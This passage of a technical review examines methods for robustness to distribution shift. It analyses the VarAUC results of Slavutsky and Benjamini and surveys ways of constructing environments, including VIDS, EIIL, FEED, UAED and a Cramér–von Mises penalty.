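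| IRM | 0.724 ± 0.017 | 0.806 ± 0.019 | 0.880 ± 0.023 | 0.659 ± 0.087 | 0.795 ± 0.034 |
| CLOvE | 0.745 ± 0.020 | 0.807 ± 0.018 | 0.878 ± 0.020 | 0.677 ± 0.012 | 0.800 ± 0.040 |
| VarREx | 0.729 ± 0.005 | 0.811 ± 0.018 | 0.880 ± 0.026 | 0.676 ± 0.004 | 0.805 ± 0.033 |
| VarAUC | 0.767 ± 0.008 | 0.838 ± 0.019 | 0.881 ± 0.024 | 0.697 ± 0.027 | 0.838 ± 0.049 |

On new classes with the training mixture, the averages were:

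| Method | Simulation, 5% | Simulation, 10% | Simulation, 30% | CelebA | ETHEC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.948 | 0.948 | 0.913 | 0.826 | 0.869 |
| Hierarchical sampling only | 0.945 | 0.949 | 0.917 | not tabulated | not tabulated |
| IRM | 0.945 | 0.947 | 0.909 | 0.843 | 0.879 |
| CLOvE | 0.944 | 0.949 | 0.911 | 0.853 | 0.888 |
| VarREx | 0.949 | 0.948 | 0.910 | 0.834 | 0.877 |
| VarAUC | 0.950 | 0.947 | 0.912 | 0.836 | 0.872 |

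VarAUC has the highest AUC of the four penalties after every shift. Its gain over ERM is 0.036 and 0.030 in the two severe simulations, 0.031 on CelebA and 0.052 on ETHEC. In the mild simulation, where the minority already makes up 30% of the training classes, ERM loses only 0.030 to the shift and no penalty improves on it. (The paper's table highlights VarAUC's 0.881 as the best result there, although ERM has 0.883.)

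VarAUC performs about as well as ERM when the mixture stays the same. Its AUC on the training mixture is within 0.002 of ERM's in all three simulations and slightly higher on both image datasets.

### How much of the loss VarAUC recovers

VarAUC loses less performance than ERM under the shift, but most of the loss remains in the simulation with a 10% minority and on CelebA. In the simulation, ERM falls by 0.140 and VarAUC by 0.109. On CelebA, the falls are 0.160 and 0.139. The improvement is much larger on ETHEC, where ERM falls by 0.083 and VarAUC by 0.034.

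In the simulation, the linear map outputs 16 numbers, which is too few to keep all 25 informative coordinates separate but enough for the five shared coordinates and the majority's ten. A more robust representation could instead keep the five shared coordinates and five from each specialised group, all with equal weight. By an approximate calculation that is not in the paper, its AUC would be about 0.90 under both mixtures. This is only a rough guide, because the calculation uses squared Euclidean distance, while the experiments used an angle-based distance. On this estimate, VarAUC's AUC of 0.838 closes about a third of the gap between ERM and this balanced representation.

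The balanced representation would also have a lower AUC than ERM on the training mixture, about 0.90 compared with 0.948. VarAUC's AUC was only 0.001 lower than ERM's, which suggests that the penalty, at the weight used, changed the representation only modestly.

On CelebA, the fall from 0.836 to 0.697 may be partly because blond celebrities are harder for any network to tell apart. Most blond people in CelebA are women, so the shift in hair colour is also a shift in sex. After the shift, most negative pairs consist of two women, and features that distinguish men from women do not help separate them. A network trained mainly on blond people would show how high the AUC on the shifted test set can go, but the comparison does not include one.

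The absolute scores on CelebA are also low for face recognition. The network is small, and it reaches an AUC of only 0.826 with ERM, even without a shift. The experiment compares the training methods fairly on one small network, but it provides little evidence about how much a modern face recognition system would gain.

### Statistical strength on real images

To test the improvements over ERM, Slavutsky and Benjamini used one-sided paired t-tests, which compare the methods repetition by repetition. They then applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which raises p-values to allow for the number of tests. These are the corrected values:

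| Dataset | VarAUC | VarREx | CLOvE | IRM | Hierarchical sampling only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.0058 | < 0.0001 | 0.0119 | 0.6117 | 0.0154 |
| ETHEC | 0.0383 | 0.0383 | 0.0383 | 0.1290 | 0.7677 |

The correction can give several tests the same p-value, so the three identical p-values for ETHEC do not mean that the evidence is equally strong for all three penalties. On CelebA, VarREx gains only 0.010 but has the smallest p-value, because that gain was very consistent between runs.

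VarAUC was less consistent than ERM on CelebA, with a standard deviation of 0.027 compared with 0.001. If its results are roughly normally distributed, about one VarAUC network in eight would have a lower AUC after the shift than a typical ERM network, so a developer who trains a single network cannot count on the average gain. IRM's standard deviation of 0.087 suggests that at least one of its runs failed badly.

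None of the tests compares VarAUC with another penalty. Its lead over VarREx is 0.021 on CelebA and 0.033 on ETHEC. Assuming ten repetitions and independent runs, these leads would be about 2.4 and 1.8 standard errors. A paired test might be more conclusive, but it requires the results of the individual runs. In the simulations with a 5% and a 10% minority, the lead over VarREx is large compared with the variation between runs.

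The number of repetitions is unclear, because the paper gives it as ten in the main text's figure and as five in the caption of the table of exact scores. The p-values are more consistent with ten. With five, VarAUC's average gain and spread on CelebA would give a p-value of at least about 0.02 before correction, and correction cannot lower that to the reported 0.0058. Either the caption is wrong, or the table and the tests come from different sets of runs.

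### Sampling without a penalty

In the simulation, hierarchical sampling without the penalty gave an AUC after the shift within 0.004 of ERM's, so VarAUC's gain there comes from the penalty.

This is expected from how the environments are built. A randomly drawn environment of two classes contains two minority classes as often as a random negative pair does. Grouping the pairs into environments changes how often each kind of pair occurs within each environment, but not their average frequency across all environments. Without a penalty that compares environments, the network minimises almost the same average loss as before.

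On the image datasets, the effect of sampling is harder to measure because Slavutsky and Benjamini plotted the results of hierarchical sampling but did not tabulate them. On ETHEC, the one-sided p-value of 0.77 implies that hierarchical sampling was slightly worse than ERM on average. On CelebA, it was significantly better, possibly because it gives each person the same weight, whereas people with many photographs may count for more in ERM's random pairs. Some of VarAUC's gain of 0.031 on CelebA may therefore come from the sampling.

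The CelebA results without a shift also suggest a more general benefit. All four penalties raised the AUC on the training mixture, and CLOvE raised it by 0.027, more than twice its gain after the shift. VarAUC gained 0.010 on the training mixture and 0.031 after the shift, so about a third of its improvement appears even when the proportion of blond people is unchanged. A penalty that only made the network less sensitive to hair colour would probably not raise the AUC without a shift, but better sampling or an additional incentive to rank pairs correctly could.

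### VarREx in the text and in the table

In the simulation with a 5% minority, the paper describes both variance penalties as significantly better than the other approaches after the shift. The published table does not support this for VarREx, whose AUC is 0.729, compared with 0.731 for ERM. With a 10% minority, VarREx gains only 0.003.

An earlier draft of the paper shows where the description probably came from. It reports different results for the same simulations:

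| Minority share and version | ERM | VarREx | VarAUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5%, draft | 0.738 | 0.815 | 0.833 |
| 5%, published | 0.731 | 0.729 | 0.767 |
| 10%, draft | 0.797 | 0.856 | 0.873 |
| 10%, published | 0.808 | 0.811 | 0.838 |
| 30%, draft | 0.902 | 0.911 | 0.899 |
| 30%, published | 0.883 | 0.880 | 0.881 |

In the draft, VarREx does have a large advantage over ERM in the severe shifts. The appendix of the published paper still gives AUCs of 0.902 for ERM and 0.911 for VarREx in the mild shift. These figures match the draft's table but not the published one, so Slavutsky and Benjamini seem to have replaced the results without fully revising the text. They do not explain why the results changed.

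VarAUC leads VarREx under the severe shifts in both the draft and the published table, so that ranking is fairly stable. But VarAUC's gain over ERM fell by more than half between the two versions, and VarREx's gain almost disappeared. The size of the benefit evidently depends on some detail of the implementation or the data that the paper does not identify.

In additional simulations with a 10% minority, Slavutsky and Benjamini changed one setting at a time and ran five repetitions of each case. They reduced the output of the linear map to 4 or 8 numbers, made the specialised coordinates more or less specialised, or made 30% or 70% of the pairs negative. Both variance penalties improved significantly on ERM in all six cases, with corrected p-values of at most 0.0041. CLOvE did so only with the smaller outputs, and IRM never did.

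These results are hard to reconcile with the published main simulation. VarREx improved on ERM with p < 0.0001 when 30% or 70% of the pairs were negative, but made almost no difference when 50% were. The additional results fit the draft's main simulation much better and may come from the same version of the experiment. They are reasonable evidence that a variance penalty can help in a range of settings, but not that VarREx works as well as the text implies.

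According to the paper, all versions of the algorithm improve on ERM to some extent in the image experiments. On CelebA, IRM's average is 0.007 lower than ERM's.

### Which features the networks used

To find out what the penalties changed, Slavutsky and Benjamini examined the linear map in the simulation. If w_ij is the weight with which coordinate i enters output j, they define the importance of coordinate i as

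| Σ_j w_ij / Σ_i′ Σ_j w_i′j |

ERM gave the most importance to the majority's coordinates and little to the shared coordinates or the minority's. The variance penalties gave less importance to the majority's informative coordinates than to the shared coordinates or the minority's. All methods gave little importance to the uninformative coordinates.

This agrees with the theory that average loss favours the majority's features, but the importance measure adds the weights before taking the absolute value, so positive and negative weights cancel. A coordinate with weight 1 in one output and −1 in another has an importance of zero, although it affects Euclidean distances as much as a coordinate with weight 1 in both. Adding the squared weights would avoid this problem.

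The penalty probably moved the representation away from the majority's features less than the importance scores indicate. A network that relied least on those features should separate majority classes less well than ERM does, but VarAUC has almost the same AUC as ERM on the training mixture, where most negative pairs consist of two majority classes.

Even if the scores are accurate, giving the majority's features the least weight does not treat both types equally. This weighting helps when the mixture reverses, the only kind of shift in the experiments, but it would help less if the minority grew from 10% to 40% of the classes.

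### Gains on minority negative pairs

On the image datasets, Slavutsky and Benjamini compared the losses of individual pairs after training with ERM and with VarAUC. They divided the pairs by type of class and by whether the two inputs matched. The clearest difference was in negative pairs of two minority classes, such as two blond people, most of which had a lower loss with VarAUC. The differences in the other groups were smaller, and ERM did better on positive pairs.

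This pattern is expected if ERM is weak because such pairs are rare in training. After the shift on CelebA, they make up about nine in ten negative pairs.

However, the comparison used training pairs, so it shows what the networks fitted, not what they learned about new people. A change in the scale of the distances could also produce part of the pattern. If VarAUC places the members of every pair somewhat further apart, losses fall for negative pairs inside the margin and rise for positive pairs. Majority negative pairs would change little if most of them already lay beyond the margin. A change of scale alone would not change the AUC, so it cannot explain VarAUC's higher AUC after the shift. Measuring the AUC for each kind of negative pair on unseen classes would show directly where the improvement occurred.

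### Choosing the penalty weight without the attribute

To choose λ without group labels for the true attribute, Slavutsky and Benjamini created an artificial one. They used principal component analysis to find the first principal component, the direction along which the inputs vary most. They ranked the examples by their position along this direction, labelled the top 10% as one type and the rest as the other, and chose the settings that were most robust to a shift in this artificial attribute.

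The selected penalty weights were:

| Penalty | Simulation | CelebA | ETHEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRM | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.02 |
| CLOvE | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.05 |
| VarREx | 3.0 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| VarAUC | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The weight for VarREx varies by a factor of 300 between tasks, and the weight for VarAUC by a factor of 7.5. The smaller variation is a practical advantage for VarAUC, whose AUCs always lie between 0 and 1. However, three tasks are too few to show that a weight of about 0.2 generally suits images.

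The comparison favoured ERM, because all methods used the learning rate that worked best for ERM. But Slavutsky and Benjamini searched for the penalty weight in only one repetition. VarAUC's results on the image datasets vary considerably between runs, so the search may have selected a weight that did well by chance.

It is also unclear why a stand-in built this way should resemble the real attribute. In the Gaussian model with a 10% minority, the coordinates serving the majority vary most, so the first principal component lies among them. The model's variances imply that about 98% of the examples in the top 10% along this direction belong to the majority type. The stand-in therefore divides the majority by position and gives almost no information about which type a class belongs to. VarAUC still improved robustness to the real attribute, which suggests that a wide range of penalty weights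 may work or that the stand-in need not be a close match. A comparison with a random attribute could distinguish these explanations, but the experiments did not include one.

The stand-in also differs from the formal problem in that an attribute is a property of classes, but the ranking applies to individual examples. Photographs of the same person may therefore fall on both sides of the division, and the paper does not specify how the search handled such people.

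### The range of shifts tested

Every experiment changes the proportions of two types of class. Slavutsky and Benjamini leave shifts in several correlated attributes to future work, although their CelebA test already includes such a shift in practice because hair colour is related to sex. They do not test attributes with many values, such as age, or populations in which several rare types become common at once. If ten rare types each make up 1% of the classes, an environment of two classes contains two classes of the same rare type about once in a thousand draws, compared with once in a hundred for a single rare type that makes up 10%.

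Slavutsky and Benjamini have released their code. One repetition of all methods on a single A100 graphics processor took about 2 hours for the simulation, 7 hours for ETHEC and 12 hours for CelebA. Replication therefore needs only modest computing resources, but no one appears to have published an independent replication.

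## Other ways to build environments from one dataset

Slavutsky and Benjamini make synthetic environments by sampling a few classes at a time. Other researchers sample individual data points, split the data according to an earlier model's errors, or alter the data and learn which alterations to use. These other researchers developed their methods for classification and regression, and none tested them on verification.

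| Construction | What goes in | How the environments arise | What training balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small bootstrap samples | Labelled examples | Random draws with replacement | A Bayesian training objective, through its variance |
| Split by a reference model | Labelled examples and a model trained on them | Separating examples that fit the model's predictions from those that do not | The IRM condition, the variance of risk or the largest risk |
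| Learned transformations | Labelled examples and a family of alterations, such as rotations | Alterations drawn from a distribution that changes during training | The same quantities, measured over that distribution |

### Bootstrap samples and VIDS

Neural networks are often overconfident about inputs unlike their training data. *Quantifying Uncertainty in the Presence of Distribution Shifts* (Slavutsky and Blei, 2025) addresses this problem under covariate shift with a method called VIDS. In a standard Bayesian neural network, the probability distribution over the parameters depends only on the training data. In VIDS it also depends on the new input, so an unusual input can widen the range of plausible parameters and make the prediction less certain.

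VIDS needs examples of shifted inputs to learn this dependence, but developers rarely have them in advance, so it draws synthetic environments from the training set. Each environment has a large sample that serves as training data and a small sample (20 or 50 points in the experiments) whose inputs stand in for new data. Statisticians normally use such bootstrap samples because most resemble the original data. Slavutsky and Blei call their approach an inverse bootstrap because they are interested in the few that do not.

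Write F_ℓ for the training objective in environment ℓ, a lower bound on the log-likelihood that training tries to raise. Across L environments, VIDS maximises

Σ_ℓ F_ℓ − τ · Var(F_1, …, F_L)

This is the VarREx penalty applied to a Bayesian objective. (The paper prints a plus sign before τ, but its algorithm maximises the objective, so a plus sign would reward differences between environments.)

The theoretical case for the method is a proposition about sampling. Divide the input space into k bins, and let p and p* be the shares of the training data and the unseen data in each bin. Suppose that every bin with unseen data also contains training data. Then for any tolerance ε > 0 and any failure probability α > 0, there are a sample size m and a number of samples L such that, with probability at least 1 − α, at least one sample has bin shares p̂ with

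Σ_i |p̂(i) − p*(i)| ≤ ε

The proof sets m to 2(k − 1)/ε, rounded up, so that some possible sample matches p* closely enough. It then shows that the chance of drawing such a sample is at least

ξ = e^(−m · KL(q ‖ p)) / (m + 1)^k

where q is p* rounded to multiples of 1/m, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far q is from p. Because ξ is positive, log(α)/log(1 − ξ) draws are enough.

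The number of samples needed can be enormous. Suppose there are two bins, and the rare one holds 10% of the training data. With a tolerance of 0.2 and a failure probability of 5%, each sample has ten points. An exact calculation shows that 42 samples are enough if the rare bin grows to 40% of the unseen data, but about 8 million are needed if it grows to 90%. More bins make the problem harder, and a realistic description of images would need a great many.

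In the CelebA experiments, the training data has a 90:10 attribute mixture and the test data reverses it. VIDS drew ten samples of 20 images in each of 50 training steps. The most extreme of these 500 samples would typically contain about seven images (35%) with the value that is rare in training, compared with 90% of images in the test set. VIDS therefore did not train on anything close to the test mixture, and any benefit from the environments came from milder variation.

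Slavutsky and Blei compared VIDS with DUL, DUE and SNGP, three other methods for estimating uncertainty. In a simulated regression task, the training inputs lie between 0 and 0.5 and the test inputs between 0 and 1. In a simulated classification task, the training data contain no inputs between 0.3 and 0.7.

| Method | Regression error (RMSE) | Classification accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
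| VIDS | 0.068 | 90.0% | 0.011 |
| DUL | 0.081 | 90.0% | 0.018 |
| DUE | 0.110 | 88.0% | 0.034 |
| SNGP | 0.488 | 84.4% | 0.099 |

These are good results, but the proposition does not explain them. Both simulations test the model on inputs from regions without training data, and resampling inputs below 0.5 cannot produce an input of 0.8. The paper extends the proposition to empty bins only when the whole shift is already smaller than ε, so the extension adds little.

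On real data, VIDS had the highest accuracy in six image classification experiments, three with corrupted images and three with CelebA attributes. It also had the lowest average error on three regression datasets. The comparison does not include VIDS without the variance penalty, so it is unclear how much the balancing contributes beyond the new Bayesian model.

### EIIL: splitting the data by a model's errors

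Random samples rarely differ much from the full dataset, so another approach is to search for a split that makes the environments as different as possible. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, introduced this idea as EIIL. It has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ, usually with ERM.
2. Keep Φ fixed and assign the training examples to two environments so that Φ violates the IRM condition as strongly as possible.
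3. Keep the environments fixed and train a new model from scratch with IRM or group DRO.

For the second step, EIIL gives each example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e. The risk in that environment is

R_e(w) = (1/N) · Σ_i q_i(e) · ℓ(w · Φ(x_i), y_i)

where N is the total number of examples and w is the dummy multiplier from IRMv1. EIIL chooses the probabilities q to maximise the size of the derivative of R_e at w = 1. IRM training changes the model to reduce this derivative, whereas EIIL changes the environments to increase it.

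Waterbirds, a standard test for such methods, consists of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show waterbirds on land.

Consider a smaller version with 100 waterbirds, 95 of them on water, and 100 landbirds, 95 of them on land. Suppose the reference model looks only at the background. It gives a 95% probability of a waterbird for water and 5% for land, which are the correct frequencies. With logistic loss, each image whose background matches the bird contributes −0.147 to the sum of derivatives, and each mismatched image contributes 2.80. After division by N = 200, three possible splits have these derivatives:

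| Split | Environment 1 | Environment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random halves, on average | 0 | 0 |
| Waterbirds and landbirds | 0 | 0 |
| Matching and mismatched backgrounds | −0.14 | 0.14 |

EIIL puts the 190 matching images in one environment and the ten mismatched ones in the other because no other split gives a larger derivative. A water background then always indicates a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second. The bird's shape indicates the same class in both, so IRM relies on the shape rather than the background. Group DRO reaches a similar result because a classifier that uses the background is wrong on every image in the second environment.

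The table also shows an advantage of using the derivative. Creager and colleagues describe a simpler criterion, which groups examples with similar predictions and compares their average labels between environments. This criterion gives the split by bird type as high a score as the split by background, even though a model cannot learn to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds from an environment that contains only waterbirds.

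On the real Waterbirds dataset, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%. Group DRO with the true group labels reached 84.6%, so EIIL closed about three quarters of the gap between ERM and Group DRO. On CivilComments, a dataset of online comments, EIIL raised worst-group accuracy from 61.6% to 67.0%. On Colored MNIST, IRM reached 68.4% with EIIL's environments and 65.5% with the original ones. The original environments are less informative because colour predicts the label almost equally well in both.

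EIIL scores higher in later comparisons. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, list its worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 87.3%, a figure taken from earlier work. They also classify EIIL as a method that uses group labels in the validation data. Using these labels may account for some of the difference, and it means that the higher score is not evidence of how well EIIL performs when the attribute is unknown.

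### Why the reference model must learn the unstable feature

EIIL builds environments in which the features used by the reference model predict the label differently, without testing whether those features are unstable. If the reference model had learned to recognise birds by shape, EIIL would separate the images whose shape that model misread, and the second stage would learn to rely less on shape.

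In Colored MNIST with little label noise, for example, the digit might match the label in 90% of the images and the colour in 85%. A reference model that relies on the better feature then predicts from the digit. EIIL puts the images whose digit matches the label into one environment and the rest into the other, so the relationship between digit and label reverses between them. The colour, which depends on the label and not directly on the digit, still matches the label in 85% of the images in both. IRM therefore discards the digit and keeps the colour, and accuracy falls to 10% in a test environment where the colour is usually wrong. Creager and colleagues found that EIIL generalised well when the label noise was high but poorly when it was low.

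Real reference models usually learn a mixture of features. Garg and colleagues, who use a model's errors to build a tree of classifiers, give a formula for how well errors identify the minority. Let ρ be the share of images whose background matches the bird, and ε the share of predictions that do not follow the background. Assuming that ε is the same for matching and mismatched images, the proportion of errors that have a mismatched background is

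(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 0.95 and ε = 0.02, mismatched images make up only 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. Their share of the errors falls to 17% at ε = 0.2. At ε = 0.5 it is 5%, the same as their share of the data, so the errors contain no information about the background.

A large reference model trained for too long eventually fits every training image, leaving no errors from which to build environments. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (2023) avoids this by training two networks on separate halves of the data and using each network's confident mistakes on the other half. The method also needs no group labels in the validation data. With XRM's environments, group DRO reached 87% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, the same as with human annotations.

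### FEED and ProME

FEED (frustratingly easy environment discovery) deliberately trains a biased reference model. It randomly splits the data into two environments and trains a network only on the first. After each pass, it moves the examples that the network classifies correctly into the first environment and the rest into the second. The network therefore keeps training on examples that fit its current rule and has less chance to memorise the exceptions.

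FEED also changes the loss. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the generalised cross-entropy loss is

(1 − p^c) / c

with c between 0 and 1. Its gradient equals the ordinary cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p^c. With c = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 has a multiplier of 0.93 and one with p = 0.1 has a multiplier of 0.20. Easy examples therefore have more influence, which strengthens whatever the network learned first.

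On Waterbirds, FEED put 50 of the 56 waterbirds pictured on land into the second environment. Most of the other six had backgrounds that resembled water. On Colored MNIST, it separated the images exactly by whether colour and label agreed, even with only 10% label noise, where EIIL fails. In a harder task, the unstable feature was a small square in the corner of the image instead of colour. This task required the generalised loss, because with ordinary cross-entropy FEED divided the images by label, which does not help the second stage.

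FEED still assumes that the unstable feature is easier to learn. When its developers reversed the Colored MNIST task, making colour the correct answer and the digit the misleading clue, the network learned colour from the start. Strengthening the first feature learned would then strengthen the right one, and a split based on the network's errors would push the second stage towards the digit.

ProME, a method from August 2026, depends on a similar assumption, which Wang and colleagues call the shortcut-first hypothesis. After brief ERM training, they measure how strongly each example's representation supports its label, compared with typical examples of each class. They split the data at the median of this score and train with both the IRMv1 and VarREx penalties. A median split produces two large environments and does not require estimating the minority's size, but it limits how much the environments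 can differ. If 5% of the images have mismatched backgrounds, even a perfect ranking gives environments in which 10% and 0% of the images are mismatched, compared with 100% and 0% in the EIIL example.

### Learning the environments during training

EIIL and FEED fix the environments before the final model begins training, whereas *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) adjusts them throughout training. Its method, UAED, requires a family of transformations T_γ, such as rotations by an angle γ or recolourings in which a share γ of the colours disagree with the label. Each value of γ defines an environment, and a distribution Π_φ with parameters φ determines how often training uses it.

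The model's parameters θ and the distribution's parameters φ share one objective:

J(θ, φ) = E_γ[R_γ(θ)] + λ · P(θ, φ) + β · KL(Π_φ ‖ Π_0)

Here R_γ is the risk in environment γ, P is a balancing penalty, and Π_0 is a fixed starting distribution. In the adaptive version of IRM, P is the average squared IRMv1 derivative over Π_φ. In the adaptive version of VarREx, it is the variance of the risk over Π_φ. Each training step updates the distribution and then the model, with learning rates η_φ and η_θ:

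φ ← φ − η_φ · ∇_φ J(θ, φ)

θ ← θ − η_θ · ∇_θ J(θ, φ)

Both updates reduce the same objective, so the method does not search for difficult environments as EIIL does. If Π_φ put all its weight on one value of γ, the variance penalty would be zero for any model. Only the KL term, which keeps Π_φ close to Π_0, discourages this. Matymov and colleagues say that the distribution learned on Colored MNIST maximises the IRM penalty, but the published update would reduce that penalty.

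An experiment without the KL term supports this reading of the update. On Colored MNIST, the average share of misleading colours in the learned distribution fell from 0.354 to 0.198, which makes the task easier for a model that relies on colour. Accuracy in the test environment fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

The main results for the adaptive version of IRM follow. The Colored MNIST figures come from the usual test environment, and the Rotated MNIST figures are the accuracy at the worst of five angles.

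| Dataset | Training environments | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | IRM, 10% and 20% misleading colours | 66.8% |
| Colored MNIST | IRM, 20% and 80% misleading colours | 72.2% |
| Colored MNIST | Adaptive IRM | 72.3% |
| Rotated MNIST | IRM, 0° and 90° | 65.8% |
| Rotated MNIST | Adaptive IRM | 94.2% |

Much of the gain probably comes from better training data. On Rotated MNIST, the learned distribution covers all the test angles almost evenly, including three that ordinary IRM never trained on. On Colored MNIST, colour is misleading in 35% of images on average, so it matches the label less often (65%) than the digit does (75%). An ideal ERM classifier trained on such images would follow the digit whenever the two conflict, and would reach 75% accuracy at any colour frequency without a balancing penalty. The comparison does not include ERM trained on the learned environments.

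The variance penalty did help on Waterbirds. With a small network, the adaptive version of VarREx reached 78.0% worst-group accuracy. Without the penalty it reached 74.5%, about the same as the 74.0% for ordinary VarREx with fixed environments. However, these experiments did use group labels, because they relied on worst-group accuracy on validation data to decide when to stop training.

Matymov and colleagues also report that the variance of the loss between environments on Colored MNIST was about 0.01 for IRM and 0.0001 for the adaptive version, which is a tenfold reduction in standard deviation. This is consistent with a classifier that ignores colour, since such a classifier would have the same loss at every colour frequency. They present the drop as confirmation of their theory, but the relevant proposition only bounds the gap between two ways of averaging losses and does not prove that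 training reduces the variance of those losses.

Their robustness guarantee is also weak for the shifts in the experiments. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound on the risk increases by √(KL(G ‖ Π_φ)/2) when the environments at deployment follow another distribution G. If Π_φ is uniform over five angles and all images at deployment have the same angle, the increase is 0.90, so the bound is almost meaningless.

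When the attribute is unknown, the larger obstacle is choosing the transformations, because a developer who supplies recolourings has already guessed that colour may be unstable. Rotating or recolouring photographs also changes the distribution of inputs within each class, whereas a shift in attribute mixture changes which classes occur.

### Random sampling or a targeted split

Random sampling does not require guessing which attribute will change. Hair colour, age and properties that nobody has named all vary by chance between samples. The variation is small, though. If 10% of examples have a given attribute value, its share in samples of 20 independent examples has a standard deviation of 6.7 percentage points. Smaller samples vary more but also give noisier estimates of performance.

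A targeted split can produce environments in which 0% or 100% of the examples have a given attribute value. If the dataset is large, each environment can contain enough examples to measure performance accurately. However, the split has to concentrate on one pattern, and it may not be possible to tell from a single dataset which pattern will change. *ZIN* (2022) derives formal conditions for this problem.

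Targeted splits might also work for verification, but the reference model would have to depend on many of the majority's features. In the two-type Gaussian model with 90% of classes of type a₁, only 1% of negative pairs consist of two a₂ classes. If the reference model uses a single coordinate that is useful for a₁, the variances imply that these pairs make up 1.6% of the negative pairs whose members it places at almost the same point. If it uses ten such coordinates with equal weight, they make up 43%. Its worst mistakes would then identify the minority well without type labels.

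A wrong guess does more damage in a targeted split than in a random one. If random samples happen not to vary in the relevant attribute, they give the penalty little useful information, and the model may end up close to ERM if the penalty weight is moderate. But when EIIL splits Colored MNIST by the digit, the second stage removes the stable feature and can leave the model worse than ERM.

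## Synthetic environments made by reweighting along the model's predictions

*Causal Robustness from Synthetic Environments* (Yang, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2026) creates environments by reweighting a single dataset according to the predictions of the model being trained. Random samples and targeted splits, by contrast, don't depend on that model's behaviour. One environment might consist mostly of inputs with low predictions, and another mostly of inputs with high ones. The method needs no environment labels, list of attributes or reference model. It applies to regression, where the model predicts a number, and uses squared error as its loss.

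### Equal error at every predicted level

Let g(x) be the prediction for input x, y the correct answer, and R = (y − g(x))² the squared error. A synthetic environment gives each example a weight w(g(x)) that is never negative and averages 1. Because the weight depends only on the prediction, examples with the same prediction keep their relative frequencies. Their mean squared error,

m(t) = E[R | g(x) = t],

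is therefore the same in every environment, and only the frequency of each predicted value t changes. The risk in an environment is

E[w(g(x)) · m(g(x))]

Risk is equal in all these environments exactly when m, the mean squared error at each predicted level, is constant. The risk then equals that constant whatever the weights. If m varies, an environment that gives more weight to predictions with above-average error has a higher risk than the original data.

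Nobody can check every possible weighting, but checking thresholds on the prediction is enough. Each threshold s gives an environment containing only the examples with predictions up to s. If the risk in every such environment equals the overall risk r, then the total error up to any threshold is r times the number of examples up to it. Subtracting the totals for two thresholds shows that the mean error in the band between them is also r, however narrow the band.

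Constant error is desirable because the causal predictor has it. Yang and colleagues assume that the answer is a function g₀ of its causes plus noise that is independent of g₀(x). The only error of the causal predictor g₀ is then the noise, so its error is the same at every predicted level. A predictor that also uses effects of the answer often has larger errors at some levels than at others.

### The Cramér–von Mises penalty

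Yang and colleagues combine all the thresholds into one penalty:

T(g) = average over s of (E[R · 1(g(x) ≤ s)] − r · P(g(x) ≤ s))²

The thresholds s follow the distribution of the predictions, and 1(…) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The name Cramér–von Mises (CvM) comes from a classical measure of the distance between two distribution functions. Training minimises r + λ · T(g).

Suppose a model makes only three predictions, low, middle and high, each for a third of the examples. Their mean squared errors are 1, 2 and 3, so the overall risk is 2.

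| Examples kept | Share of the data | Risk | Risk minus overall risk | (Share × difference)² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1/3 | 1 | −1 | 1/9 |
| Low and middle | 2/3 | 1.5 | −0.5 | 1/9 |
| All | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty is the average of the last column, 2/27 or about 0.074. If the error were 2 at all three levels, it would be zero. (The theory assumes a continuous range of predictions, so the example is a simplification.)

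The penalty takes little computation once the predictions are sorted. For neural networks, Yang and colleagues replace the threshold with a sigmoid, as Slavutsky and Benjamini do for the AUC.

As with the other balancing penalties, a predictor can have a low penalty and still predict poorly. Yang and colleagues exclude constant predictors, which have only one level, but a predictor that adds a tiny multiple of an irrelevant input to the average answer still has a penalty close to zero.

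### The robustness theorem

Let u be the rank of a prediction, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. A function h of the rank defines a reweighting, in which each example has the weight

w = 1 + h(u) − (average of h)

The size of the reweighting is ‖h‖² = ∫ h′(u)² du, which is large if the weight changes steeply between neighbouring ranks. With E_h for the average over the reweighted data, the theorem is

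E[R] + λ · T(g) = max over h of { E_h[R] − ‖h‖² / (4λ) }

The penalised risk thus equals the maximum, over all these reweightings, of the risk minus a term that grows with the size of the reweighting. A larger λ shrinks this term, so the worst case involves a larger shift.

In the three-level example, the worst-case weights are 1 − 2λ/9 for low predictions, 1 for middle ones and 1 + 2λ/9 for high ones. This calculation uses a discrete version of the cost and is not in the paper. At λ = 4.5 the weights are 0, 1 and 2. Subtracting the cost of 0.33 from the reweighted risk of 2.67 gives 2.33, which equals 2 + 4.5 · 2/27.

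Above λ = 4.5, the weight on low predictions becomes negative, so the worst case is no longer a probability distribution. At λ = 9, for example, the weights are −1, 1 and 3, and the penalised risk is 2.67. The highest risk that non-negative weights can give is 2.52, so the penalised risk is only an upper bound.

Yang and colleagues prove that the worst case is a real distribution whenever λ ≤ 1/(4√T(g)). This condition is conservative, and in the example it guarantees the result only up to λ = 0.92. But their first simulation uses λ = 10⁶, where the condition requires the penalty T(g) to be below about 10⁻¹³. When λ is this large, it is safest to read the theorem as an upper bound.

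The guarantee does not cover changes in how the answer depends on the input. Reweighting inputs leaves this relationship intact, so it cannot represent a population in which the same input has a different typical answer.

The guarantee also doesn't cover many changes in the mix of attributes. Suppose two groups each make up half the data at every predicted value, and the mean squared error is always 1 for one group and 3 for the other. The overall error is then 2 at every predicted value, so the penalty is zero. But the risk rises to 3 if the model is used only on the second group. The method protects against a shift in an unknown attribute only to the extent that the shift acts like a reweighting of predicted values.

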